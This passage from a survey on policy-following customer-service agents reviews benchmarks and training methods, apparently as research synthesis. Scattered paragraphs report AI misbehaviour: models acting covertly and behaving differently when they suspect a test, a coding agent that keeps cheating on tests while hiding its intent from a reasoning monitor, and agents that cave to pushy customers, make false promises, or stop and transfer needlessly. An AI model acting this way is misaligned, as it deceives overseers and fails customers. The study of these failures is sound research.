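On Claude models, the effort setting affects more than reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* explains that at lower levels the model tends to make fewer tool calls, go straight to action and write terse confirmations. For a service agent, skipping a read call can leave a condition unchecked, and a terse confirmation may omit the constraint the customer needed to hear, as in the garden hose case.

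The warning is most explicit for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic aims at high-volume work where speed matters. At low effort and with long agent prompts, this model is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Anthropic recommends high effort for strict instruction following. A service agent with the airline's rules in its system prompt has a fairly long prompt and needs to follow it strictly.

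Even so, OpenAI lists customer support among the common uses of low effort. It reserves medium for tasks that involve planning and judgement and where reliability matters. The same agent answers questions about baggage allowances, which fits low effort, and decides whether to cancel a ticket, which fits medium better. Both companies now let developers change the effort during a conversation on some models, so an operator need not pick one level for everything. OpenAI also advises developers to tell the model how to verify its work, and not to rely mainly on effort to recover quality.

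### The same model with more or less reasoning

If reasoning helps an agent follow rules, the same model should do better on service tasks when it reasons more. The results of published comparisons conflict.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including the airline tasks of τ-bench, and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs. On the airline tasks all three models they compared did worse with more reasoning:

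| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% (off) | 32% (high) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% (off) | 44% (high) |
| o4-mini | 22% (low) | 18% (high) |

With only 50 tasks, a single run's score has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1's 22-point drop is probably real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 12-point drop could be chance, and o4-mini's 4-point drop is very little evidence of a real change.

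Anthropic's airline test had found the opposite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its plain agent scored 33 percent, while the same model without reasoning scored 56 percent here. The surrounding software evidently matters a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues used a multi-purpose agent because they had to discard the one built for τ-bench after finding that test data had leaked into it. They also report that LiteLLM, the library connecting their software to the models, did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first. That doesn't explain the Claude results, but it shows how a comparison of reasoning settings can end up measuring the effects of the surrounding software instead.

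Two training studies happen to allow another comparison, this time on τ²-bench. Zhao and colleagues, whose method comes up again below, tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, tested models of the same names in a setup where the agent writes reasoning before each tool call. Both studies also ran GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning. The success rates in percent were:

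| Model | Study | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Zhao and colleagues | 41.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Chen and colleagues | 45.6 | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | Zhao and colleagues | 64.9 | 36.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Chen and colleagues | 64.0 | 50.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhao and colleagues | 70.2 | 53.0 | 38.9 |
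| GPT-4.1 | Chen and colleagues | 71.9 | 53.0 | 39.5 |

GPT-4.1's scores differ by less than two points between the two studies, so their setups seem close enough to compare. With reasoning, the Qwen models score 14 to 19 points higher on airline tasks and 18 to 20 points higher on telecom tasks, while their retail scores barely change. This fits the earlier finding that a model can guess a shop's rules but not an airline's. However, neither study was designed to make this comparison, and the model versions may have differed.

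More reasoning doesn't reliably help beyond some point, either. Li and colleagues varied how much agents wrote in the think tool, from none to a lot, and found no dependable gain. *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports a related result from outside customer service, where models judged other agents' work. GPT-5-mini generally did better at medium effort than at low, but high effort did not consistently beat medium. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged worse with reasoning than without.

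Most of these service agents are weak compared with the 2026 models in *XYEval*, which solved 84 to 90 percent of the airline tasks. A setting that hurt Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 may not hurt a newer model trained to reason between tool calls. Operators need to run the comparison on their own agents, preferably with separate scores for refusal tasks and action tasks, which the results above don't provide.

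### Deliberative alignment

An effort setting influences how much a model reasons, but its training largely determines what it reasons about. The best-known method for training a model to reason about written rules is deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). The rules were OpenAI's own safety specifications, which set out for instance when a model should refuse a dangerous request. The method has four steps:

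1. **Generate.** A reasoning model receives a user's request together with the relevant part of the specification. It writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
2. **Filter.** A judge model, which also sees the specification, scores the results. The researchers keep only the good ones.
3. **Fine-tune without the rules.** They delete the specification from the prompts and train the model on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the answer.
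4. **Reinforce.** The model answers further requests, and a judge with access to the specification rewards answers that comply with it.

The model learns the rules mainly because the third step deletes them from the prompt. The training examples still contain reasoning that cites the rules, so the model can reproduce that reasoning only by learning them. It also learns to recall the rules before it answers. No human has to write any of the reasoning.

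In the fourth step, OpenAI deliberately shows the judge the answer but not the reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write convincing reasoning that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers.

OpenAI used the method on its o1 models, which resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. Safety training often improves one of these and worsens the other. The improvement extended to attacks in other languages and in encoded text, neither of which the safety training had included.

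In 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research applied the same training method to different rules, which forbid a model to deceive or act covertly against its instructions. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of test runs. Part of this drop may not carry over to real use, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions rarer.

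### Memorized rules and rules read at run time

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall its rules from memory. A service agent can't rely on memorized rules, or at least not for long, because the model's developer has never seen most operators' policies, policies differ between operators, and an airline may change its cancellation rule next month. The agent has to read the rule in its prompt and apply it as written.

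A memorized rule can even lead an agent to break the policy. Many real airlines let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, so a model may well have learned this rule before it reads the test airline's policy. This does the passenger no harm, because the policy contains the same rule. But if the operator shortened the window to 12 hours, an agent relying on memory would cancel tickets that the new policy doesn't allow it to cancel, and its reasoning would look just as careful as before. Changing that number in the policy and rerunning the test is an easy way to find out which rule an agent is using.

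There is only indirect evidence that training models on memorized rules also makes them better at consulting rules they have just been given. The o1 results show that the habit of consulting rules extends to new kinds of requests, but only under the rules the models had memorized. OpenAI later trained for the skill more directly with gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), a pair of open models that classify content under whatever policy the developer supplies at run time. These models show that developers can train for reading unfamiliar rules, but they label text and don't deal with an insistent customer or decide whether to make a write call.

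### Training on outcomes alone

Service agents can also learn by practising. MUA-RL, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains a model in simulated service conversations where another model plays the customer, as in τ-bench. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task correctly and 0 if it does not, with nothing extra for reasoning, looking up a record, or citing a rule.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares several runs of the same task. Each run gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the behaviour in that run more or less likely:

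advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight runs. Suppose the agent correctly refuses the passenger in five of the eight, after checking all four conditions in three runs and on a hunch in the other two. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. All five correct runs get an advantage of about +0.77, and the three runs that cancelled the ticket get about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces refusing on a hunch as strongly as checking the conditions. It favors checking only if checking leads to more successes over many tasks, for example because an agent acting on the hunch also turns away a business passenger who was entitled to cancel.

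The policy was in the prompt throughout, so this training does practise reading rules at run time. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B with built-in reasoning switched off, the τ²-bench scores in percent were:

| Stage | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| After about 2,000 example conversations | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 |

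The large retail and airline gains may come from the model learning those two policies, or even the tasks, rather than how to consult a policy. Training used all 165 retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench, and τ²-bench only revised those domains. Telecom is a cleaner test because its rules played no part in training. There the gain over the untrained model is 3.5 points, or four tasks out of 114, and the two smaller models gained 3.5 and 2.7 points. Some of the training seems to carry over to an unfamiliar policy, but it leads to few additional completed tasks. On the tasks it failed, Qwen3-32B did meet more of the requirements, about 45 percent compared with 24 percent before training.

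During reinforcement learning, the models called the think tool less and less. Their responses stayed about the same length, while the number of turns per conversation rose and then settled at 21 to 23. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models improved through better-structured exchanges with the customer and the database, and that they dropped tools that contributed little.

This result is mildly discouraging for policy checks, because written reasoning shrank when only the outcome was rewarded. However, the study counted calls to the think tool without examining their content, so checks against the policy may have declined less than idle planning did. Built-in reasoning was also off, so the result doesn't show how the same reward would affect a model that reasons by default.

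Calls to transfer the customer to a human also fell, which would worry an operator because the airline's policy sometimes requires a transfer. An operator would also worry that Zhao and colleagues removed τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because the requirement made tool use harder to learn. An agent could then earn the full reward while telling the customer very little.

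### Correcting the reasoning during training

If all eight runs of a task fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This can happen with the passenger's case if the agent always gives in. When every run fails, Chen and colleagues' method, rollout-time intervention, repairs the reasoning of a failed run.

The repair involves three roles, and by default the model being trained plays all of them. A validator, which can see the scoring criteria, checks each step and flags errors that would make the task fail. A corrector rewrites the reasoning and tool call of the flagged step in the model's own style. A verifier then checks that the new step follows from what the agent could see.

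In the passenger's case, the validator would flag a thought such as "The passenger has confirmed, so I will cancel." An acceptable correction would check the reservation record against the four conditions and show that none holds. Saying only "This ticket must stay active" would not be acceptable, because the corrector knew that only from the scoring criteria.

A further filter discards corrections that the model would have been very unlikely to write itself. It uses perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the text. The filter keeps only corrections with a perplexity of 5 or less, which means a mean probability of at least one in five. Finally, the training puts extra weight on the tokens that the correction changed most.

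Chen and colleagues compared the method with plain GRPO on two models. The τ²-bench scores in percent were:

| Model and training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 45.6 | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 67.5 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with intervention | 73.7 | 56.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 82.5 | 60.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO | 84.2 | 75.0 | 95.6 |
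| Qwen3.5-9B, with intervention | 88.6 | 82.0 | 96.5 |

The largest gain was in telecom for the smaller model, which kept trying to call tools that only the customer can use. The corrections taught it to give the customer instructions instead, so this gain has little to do with permissions. The airline tasks are closer to the passenger's problem, and there the method beat GRPO by seven to ten points. It led the best competing method by less, 5 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3.5-9B. On pass^k averaged over one to four attempts, the larger model scored 70.5 percent in airline against 70.0 for the best competitor, so the intervention improved consistency barely more than that competitor did.

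The verifier was essential. Without it, the smaller model scored 38.6 percent on telecom, hardly better than with plain GRPO. In a separate navigation test, its score fell to 26.0 percent, below GRPO's 35.3. Chen and colleagues found that without the verifier, the accepted corrections often contained information leaked from the scoring sheet. A model trained on them learns to state conclusions it has no grounds for, and in new cases it has no scoring sheet to copy from. On a set of hard agent tasks, corrections by a much larger model also worked less well than the smaller model's own, apparently because the larger model's reasoning was too different from what the smaller one would write.

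Chen and colleagues told the validator to leave alone any step from which the agent can still succeed, so the method does not reward checking the policy itself, and a refusal based on a hunch passes. A developer might instead reward the reasoning directly, for instance by giving points when it mentions all four conditions in the cancellation rule, but a model can list them all and still cancel when the rule doesn't allow it.

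Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that such rewards can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour without stopping it. They trained a coding agent that had learned to cheat on its tests, penalising it whenever a second model spotted the intention to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A service agent trained this way could write a flawless-looking policy check for every ticket it wrongly cancels, leaving the operator without the best evidence of what went wrong.

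## Applying the policy text: the right rule and the right facts

An agent's reasoning before a write call helps only if it applies the right rule to the right facts. A note can look as careful as a correct one even when it compares the passenger's ticket with the wrong clause or relies on a booking date the passenger made up.

### The steps of a policy check

A sound check takes five steps:

1. Find the clauses that govern the planned call.
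2. List their conditions and exceptions.
3. Settle each condition from a tool result, not from the customer's word.
4. Combine the answers as the rule prescribes.
5. Act, ask for what is missing, refuse, or hand the case to a human.

For the passenger with the economy ticket, one error at any step can change the outcome:

| Step | Sound result | Possible error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The cancellation, confirmation and transfer rules | The agent finds only the confirmation rule | It gets a yes and cancels |
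| List | An unflown trip and four grounds for cancelling | It adds a fifth ground, approval by a representative | It cancels |
| Settle | Four answers of "No" from the record | It believes the passenger booked yesterday | It cancels |
| Combine | No ground holds, so no cancellation | It weighs the grounds against the passenger's hardship | It cancels as an exception |
| Choose | Refuse and explain | It transfers the passenger | A human has to give the refusal |

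In the airline policy of τ-bench, the agent has to assemble the cancellation rule from several sections. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) prints the policy. The cancellation section lets insured economy passengers cancel if "the condition is met", but only the booking section states the condition, which is a health or weather reason. The section on changes bans adding insurance after booking. An agent that reads only the cancellation section might agree to add insurance to an existing booking and then cancel it.

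The sections can also combine in the passenger's favour. Passengers can change the cabin on any reservation by paying the difference in price, and business passengers may always cancel, so this passenger could pay to upgrade to business and then cancel. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports that the reference solution to one airline task does this. The agent is still right to refuse to cancel the economy ticket, but it would be wrong to tell the passenger that there is no way to cancel.

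Models sometimes pick a clause that is true but doesn't govern the action. In a case from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a retail agent confirmed a new address with the customer before changing it. Asked which policy requirement governed the change, Anthropic's Sonnet model chose a general statement of what the agent can do instead of the rule on explicit confirmation. An agent that misses a clause can also break policy while stating correct facts. In an example from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a tool shows the agent the inviter's bonus in a referral programme, and the agent breaks the disclosure rules if it repeats the amount to the invited friend.

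Listing the conditions can also be difficult. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, working as a coding agent, complied with 78 percent of direct instructions but only 64 percent of conditional ones, and many airline rules are conditional. Some conditions are also ambiguous. The policy offers certain customers $50 per passenger if they complain about a delay and want to change or cancel, "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Cao describes a task in which the correct answer is a $150 certificate for three passengers and no change of flights. In one run, GPT-5 treated the change as a prerequisite, changed the flights, issued exactly $150 and failed the task. Careful reasoning can't settle what a clause like this means, so the operator has to clarify it.

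The agent usually has to get the facts from outside the call it plans to make. A cancellation call contains only the reservation number, which doesn't show whether any of the four grounds for cancellation applies. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counted 43 separate requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy and found that 29 of them depend on the dialogue or an earlier read call. In the telecom account rules, *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that a checker could judge only one requirement in 29 from the call's arguments alone.

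How much a wrong answer matters depends on the other answers. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) points out that some errors in judging evidence leave a decision unchanged while others reverse it. None of the four grounds applies to the passenger, so a single wrong "Yes" would cancel the ticket. If an agent judged each ground correctly 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only about 89 percent of the time. For a business passenger with no other ground, the agent would wrongly refuse only if it got the cabin wrong. When any one ground is enough, an error on a single ground is therefore more likely to reverse a correct refusal than a correct permission.

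At the last step, the agent must deny requests that the airline's policy forbids, and may transfer a customer only if the request is outside the scope of the agent's own actions. Giving a model more options can make it decide correctly less often. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested a Qwen model on clinical cases with and without the options of asking for information and deferring to a clinician. With these options, correct decisions fell from 52.5 to 39.0 percent of cases, while wrong ones fell only from 16.0 to 15.0 percent. A service agent that behaved this way would transfer many customers it could have helped.

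### Why the steps fail in a long conversation

By the time the passenger confirms a cancellation, the 167 lines of airline policy are far back in the prompt, followed by messages and tool results. Mishra and colleagues read GPT-4o's τ-bench conversations and concluded that agents forget parts of the original request, lose track of rules in the long policy, and confuse tools with similar names.

Facts can also go out of date. In one of these conversations, a retail customer wanted to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same delivered order. The agent had read the order's status correctly, and it offered to do both. Processing the return changed the status, so when the agent then tried the exchange, which requires the status "delivered", it received an error.

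Even recent models do worse when rules interact. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 240 problems in six domains, including tax and procurement, with the rules and facts spread over many files. The average score fell from 76.5 on problems with at most three rules to 23.6 on those with at least 14. The number of rules only partly explains the difficulty. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 86 percent on tax problems, which had about 12 rules on average, but 27 percent on procurement problems, which had about nine.

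*RuleTrek* also reports that GPT-6.1-Sol scored 60.4 percent when given a complete and verified set of rules, against 55.3 percent when it had to find them itself. Yet when Yuan and colleagues sorted its failures by the earliest decisive error, 54.9 percent began with choosing the wrong rules. The two results are compatible if many of those attempts would have failed later anyway, when the agent applied the rules to the facts.

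Agents can also get dates and sums wrong. The DeepSeek agent described earlier had the booking time but still treated an old booking as less than 24 hours old. In Cao's certificate task, a Mistral model issued a $50 certificate, the amount for one passenger, when three were travelling.

When a conversation grows too long, some systems have the agent summarize it and continue from the summary, but the summary can include rules that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) traced many of these invented restrictions to one vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." After the researchers replaced it with a precise one, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent. The models tested were small, but the fix takes an operator almost no effort.

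### IRMA: the rules beside the request

IRMA (Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent framework) shortens the distance between the rule and the request. Mishra and colleagues first had people rewrite customers' messages by hand, adding the relevant rules and tools, and the agent then completed most of the tasks. IRMA automates this with three modules:

- **Memory:** ordinary code stores the customer's messages.
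- **Constraints:** a separate model call lists the policy rules relevant to the latest message.
- **Tool suggestions:** another model call picks a few suitable tools and gives a one-line reason for each.

For the passenger's request, the agent's input might look like this:

```
Customer's request: cancel my reservation, my plans have changed.
Relevant rules:
- Get the user ID, reservation number and reason.
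- Transfer if the passenger has flown any segment.
- Otherwise cancel only if one of these holds: booked within
  24 hours; airline cancelled; business cabin; insurance that
  covers the reason.
- Get an explicit yes before cancelling.
Suggested tools:
- get_reservation_details: shows cabin, booking time, insurance.
- cancel_reservation: cancels the whole trip.
```

Under the agent prompt that Mishra and colleagues call FACT (follow-up question acting), the agent must check that the listed rules are met, ask when information is missing, and call a tool only when all the relevant conditions hold. If a record contradicts the customer, the agent must point out the conflict before continuing.

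The constraints module returns "None" when the customer is only answering the agent's question. The passenger's last message before a cancellation is a plain yes, so the module adds no new list of rules. The module also works from the customer's message, not the reservation record. A similar helper in *CAST* (2026) runs on tool results too, so it can pick out the rules that a newly read record makes relevant.

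Mishra and colleagues tested IRMA with GPT-4o on all the τ-bench tasks, with five runs of each. They compared it with function calling (the ordinary way of using tools), with ReAct, and with a self-reflection setup in which a second model checks planned calls. The scores in percent were:

| Method | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^5 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMA | 45.2 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 37.4 |
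| Function calling | 42.4 | 20.0 | 60.5 | 26.1 |
| ReAct | 39.6 | 18.0 | 51.8 | 22.6 |
| Self-reflection | 44.8 | 20.0 | 51.1 | 18.3 |

IRMA's advantage is in consistency. On a single attempt it is about level with function calling, but it solved 15 airline tasks all five times, compared with 10 for function calling, and 43 retail tasks compared with 30. (The paper's main comparison gives IRMA's airline pass^1 as 47.2, not 45.2.)

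The paper's headline figure, IRMA's 12.7-point lead over function calling on pass^5, excludes tasks with wrong answer keys or with simulated customers who strayed from their script. The exclusions widened the lead in percentage points because they reduced the totals to 31 airline and 105 retail tasks. Judging by the scores, IRMA's lead fell from five tasks to four in airline and stayed at 13 in retail. Mishra and colleagues nonetheless take the wider percentage gap as a sign that IRMA is robust.

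The ablations, which remove parts of the method, cover the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 41.6 | 16 |
| Constraints | 41.6 | 14 |
| Tool suggestions | 42.4 | 10 |
| Memory and constraints | 42.8 | 22 |
| Memory and tool suggestions | 44.8 | 12 |
| Constraints and tool suggestions | 38.0 | 16 |
| All three | 45.2 | 30 |
| All three, with a ReAct prompt in place of FACT | 40.0 | 22 |

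Showing the agent the relevant rules without the other two modules did no better than function calling, which scored 20 on pass^5. With all three modules and a ReAct prompt, the agent solved 11 of the 50 tasks in all five trials, one more than with function calling. Adding only the FACT prompt to function calling lowered performance by 12 percent. Differences of a few tasks could be chance, but these results give no evidence that a short list of relevant rules is enough.

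Results from other fields are similar. In *TellOnce* (2026), showing coding agents only the relevant rules instead of all of them reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) gave the relevant rules to models that moderate content. Most improved, by up to 5.5 points, but GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse.

Operators should also be careful about what else they put beside the request. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) placed earlier refund and claim decisions next to the written criteria. On close calls, the recorded outcomes of near-identical cases shifted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's decisions towards the same result by tens of percentage points. A file of past cancellations might therefore push an agent the same way as the passenger's story about an earlier representative.

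### LedgerAgent: the facts in one place

IRMA leaves the facts scattered over old tool results. An overlapping group of researchers addressed that problem next. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, keep the facts in a structured record, the ledger, which works as follows:

1. After each successful read call, ordinary code files the returned record under a fixed address, such as the reservation number.
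2. Before each model call, the code prints the whole ledger into the prompt, in addition to the policy and the conversation.
3. The model replies or proposes a tool call.
4. If the model proposes a write call, a gate, also ordinary code, tests it against rules that developers have written as small programs. The gate lets the call through, returns it with a reason so that the model can revise it, or blocks it.

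The customer's claims never enter the ledger, so a claimed approval from an earlier representative can't be recorded as fact. Write calls don't update the ledger either. After the water bottle's return, the ledger would still have listed the order as "delivered" until the agent read the order again.

The gate has 28 rules: 10 for airline, 12 for retail, 6 for telecom and none for telehealth. The rules use only facts in the ledger. If a rule requires evidence that is missing, the gate sends the call back. Otherwise, it does not treat a missing fact as a violation.

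The paper prints one run that closely matches the running example. A passenger with an uninsured basic economy ticket, booked four days earlier, demanded a cancellation and said she would not accept a refusal. The model read the reservation, which put the cabin, booking date and insurance status into the ledger. It proposed the cancellation anyway, and the gate blocked it. The passenger then asked to add insurance retroactively or speak to a supervisor. The agent explained that neither the insurance nor the cancellation was possible and escalated the case.

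The run passed because the reservation stayed unchanged. However, the gate's message suggested adding insurance "first if eligible", although the policy never allows adding it after booking. The agent also escalated a request that it should have denied under the policy, an error that comparing databases can't detect.

In one retail run, the agent promised to refund $989.70 for a tablet to the customer's Mastercard, and the customer agreed. But the order's payment history showed a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The gate returned the call for revision with this reason, which prevented the wrong refund, though the agent had already made the false promise. The customer grudgingly accepted the gift card, and the refund went through.

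Uddin and colleagues compared LedgerAgent with a standard agent that had the same policy, tools and number of model calls. They ran each task four times. For three models, the scores in percent without and with LedgerAgent on τ²-bench were:

| Model | Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | pass^1 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | pass^4 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 24.6 → 41.2 | 71.9 → 64.0 |
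| GLM-5 | pass^1 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 |
| GLM-5 | pass^4 | 40.0 → 56.0 | 26.3 → 35.1 | 50.9 → 62.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | pass^1 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | pass^4 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 7.0 → 21.1 | 53.5 → 58.8 |

Every airline and retail score rose. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested only in those two domains, gained an average of 12.2 and 15.5 points on pass^1. Agents using the method also did better on tasks that require a write, so the method did not just make them refuse more often.

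In telecom, however, pass^1 fell for all three models. One plausible reason is that many of the important facts concern the customer's phone. The agent learns them from the customer's messages, which the ledger leaves out, and the customer can change the phone's settings at any time.

The paper credits both the ledger and the gate but reports no ablation that separates their effects. The telehealth test comes closest because it ran without a gate. There, pass^1 rose by 7.5 to 10 points, or about two of the 20 tasks, while pass^4 rose for two models and fell for GLM-5.

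*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* separates the two effects better, using its own software on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Qwen3-235B passed 39 percent of runs with the policy alone, 52 percent when it also saw the relevant facts, and 54 percent when a gate blocked forbidden writes instead. The display reduced forbidden writes from 26 to 4 in 100 runs, and the gate reduced them to none. But this display gave the model more help than LedgerAgent's does, because it included the computed age of the booking and showed which write calls the rules prohibited. LedgerAgent prints the record as it is and leaves the model to subtract the dates, at least until the gate checks the call.

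Uddin and colleagues also compared LedgerAgent directly with IRMA. LedgerAgent scored 27.2 percent on pass^1 and 17.1 percent on pass^4, while IRMA scored 23.4 and 9.6 percent. They don't name the model or the domains for this comparison, and the scores are far below those in the main test. They list IRMA's token overhead as 53.1 percent and LedgerAgent's as zero, although they acknowledge elsewhere that printing the ledger makes the prompt longer.

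In 70.3 percent of LedgerAgent's remaining failures, the agent never took a required action. Often it looked everything up and then stopped or transferred the customer when it met an obstacle, such as a limit on payment methods. In the airline domain, some agents still gave in to an insistent customer and made a forbidden flight change or cabin downgrade that none of the ten airline rules blocked. *NOMOS* (2026), a method for turning written policies into code, has a similar limit. When a model judged writes against the full policy, it flagged 14 that the code had not, including a cancellation for a reason that insurance did not cover.

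### Quoting the governing clause

An operator can also require the model to quote or cite the clause that applies before it acts. A program can then verify the quotation, but there is little evidence that this requirement improves decisions.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on patient records, scores whether each policy citation points to a real passage, whether that passage supports the claim, and whether the report cites the documents that govern the case. It separately scores whether the rule was applied correctly. An agent that wrongly cancels the passenger's ticket could pass the first two tests by quoting the confirmation rule word for word. Of the three, only the third could reveal that the agent had ignored the cancellation rule, and only if it checked for clauses instead of whole documents.

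Incomplete citation is a common fault. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), reviewers checked 40 answers that were supposed to be correct decisions under written regulations and accepted 23. Most of the other 17 were incomplete or cited a wrong clause, because they relied on one clause and left out another that also decided the case.

Even a well-supported explanation can accompany a wrong decision. The agents in *Loyal Agents* (2026) had to cite their evidence in every reply. In a sample of 100 replies from a small model, 70 combined a correct action with reasoning grounded in permitted evidence, while 19 had equally grounded reasoning and the wrong action. (A later section takes up the related case of an agent that states the right verdict and then acts against it.)

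Models may also cite mainly because the prompt demands it. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) allowed models answering legal questions to leave out the exact article number when they were unsure. Three of the four models then named an exact article in only about 5 percent of their answers, and most of their other answers referred vaguely to "the Civil Code" or "the relevant provisions". Citing is easier for a service agent, because the policy is in its prompt and it can copy the clause instead of recalling it.

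*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a system for Polish procurement appeals that restricted each justification to provisions and facts it had already extracted, because models tended to cite irrelevant or nonexistent provisions. The paper reports that this lowered the risk of invented reasoning, but that result does not establish that the verdicts improved.

For the passenger's ticket, the equivalent would be the think-tool note shown earlier, with each ground copied word for word from the policy instead of paraphrased. A program could then check both the quotations and the values from the record.

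## Checklists before a write call

A think-tool note helps prevent a cancellation the airline's policy doesn't allow only if the agent writes one and covers every ground for cancelling. With a checklist, the agent or separate software must check a fixed list of conditions before a given write call. The operator can put the list in the agent's prompt or build it into software that blocks the call until the conditions have been checked.

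### A checklist in the agent's prompt

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, improved the airline prompt of a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with GEPA, an automatic method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. Under the resulting prompt, the agent must use the think tool to fill in a checklist before it cancels anything, marking each rule as pass or fail. It may cancel only if at least one of the four grounds for cancelling applies and no flight in the reservation has departed.

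The prompt's worked example closely resembles the think-tool note shown earlier. The ticket is uninsured economy, and none of the four grounds applies. One of the flights has already departed, so the second condition fails too, and the agent has to refuse and give every reason.

The agent's success rate rose from 65.3 to 79.2 percent with a prompt that included a mandatory checklist. However, Sayana and colleagues used a simplified version of τ-bench in which the first message contained all the details and no simulated customer pressed the agent. The checklist also may not have caused the gain, since a competing prompt without a mandatory checklist, written by a model the researchers trained to write prompts, scored 83.3 percent.

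The checklist also omits part of the policy. Its insurance rule requires only that the passenger bought insurance, not that the insurance covers the reason, so an insured passenger who had merely changed plans would pass.

### Why a flat list gives wrong answers

The two conditions in that prompt preserve a feature of the policy that a plain list of requirements would lose. If G1 to G4 stand for the four grounds (booked in the last 24 hours, cancelled by the airline, business cabin, insurance that covers the reason), the difference is:

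```
Policy:     no segment flown AND (G1 OR G2 OR G3 OR G4)
Flat list:  no segment flown AND G1 AND G2 AND G3 AND G4
```

Both versions refuse the passenger with the economy ticket, so testing that case would not reveal the mistake. A business passenger who booked a month ago meets G3 and may cancel under the policy, but the flat list would refuse them. It would allow a cancellation only if the passenger had booked business class within the last day, the airline had since cancelled the flight, and the passenger's insurance covered the reason.

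Strict checklists block more calls. *PolicyGuard* blocked 60.1 percent of calls when any unmet item on its generated checklist was enough to block a call, compared with 44.1 percent when the checking model could also read the policy text.

### How JevAct compiles a policy

Shoham, David and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, describe a system called JevAct that builds the checklist automatically and keeps the alternatives intact. Claude Opus 4.6 does the drafting before any customer arrives, in these steps:

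1. **Questions.** The prompt asks the model for 12 to 20 yes/no questions about each write tool. Each should test one fact that a reader could find in the conversation, preferably in a tool result, and the model marks which answer signals a violation.
2. **Rule.** A second model call joins the questions for each tool into a Boolean expression, which is true when the policy allows the write.
3. **Code.** A third call writes a function for each tool to handle dates and amounts, such as the hours since booking or the number of free bags. The function should report a violation only if the records make it certain.
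4. **Repair.** The software runs this code on write calls from earlier conversations and shows the model up to 16 that the code flagged, so that it can fix its mistakes. On airline tasks kept aside for testing, this cut false alarms from 11.3 to 1.4 percent of correct write calls.
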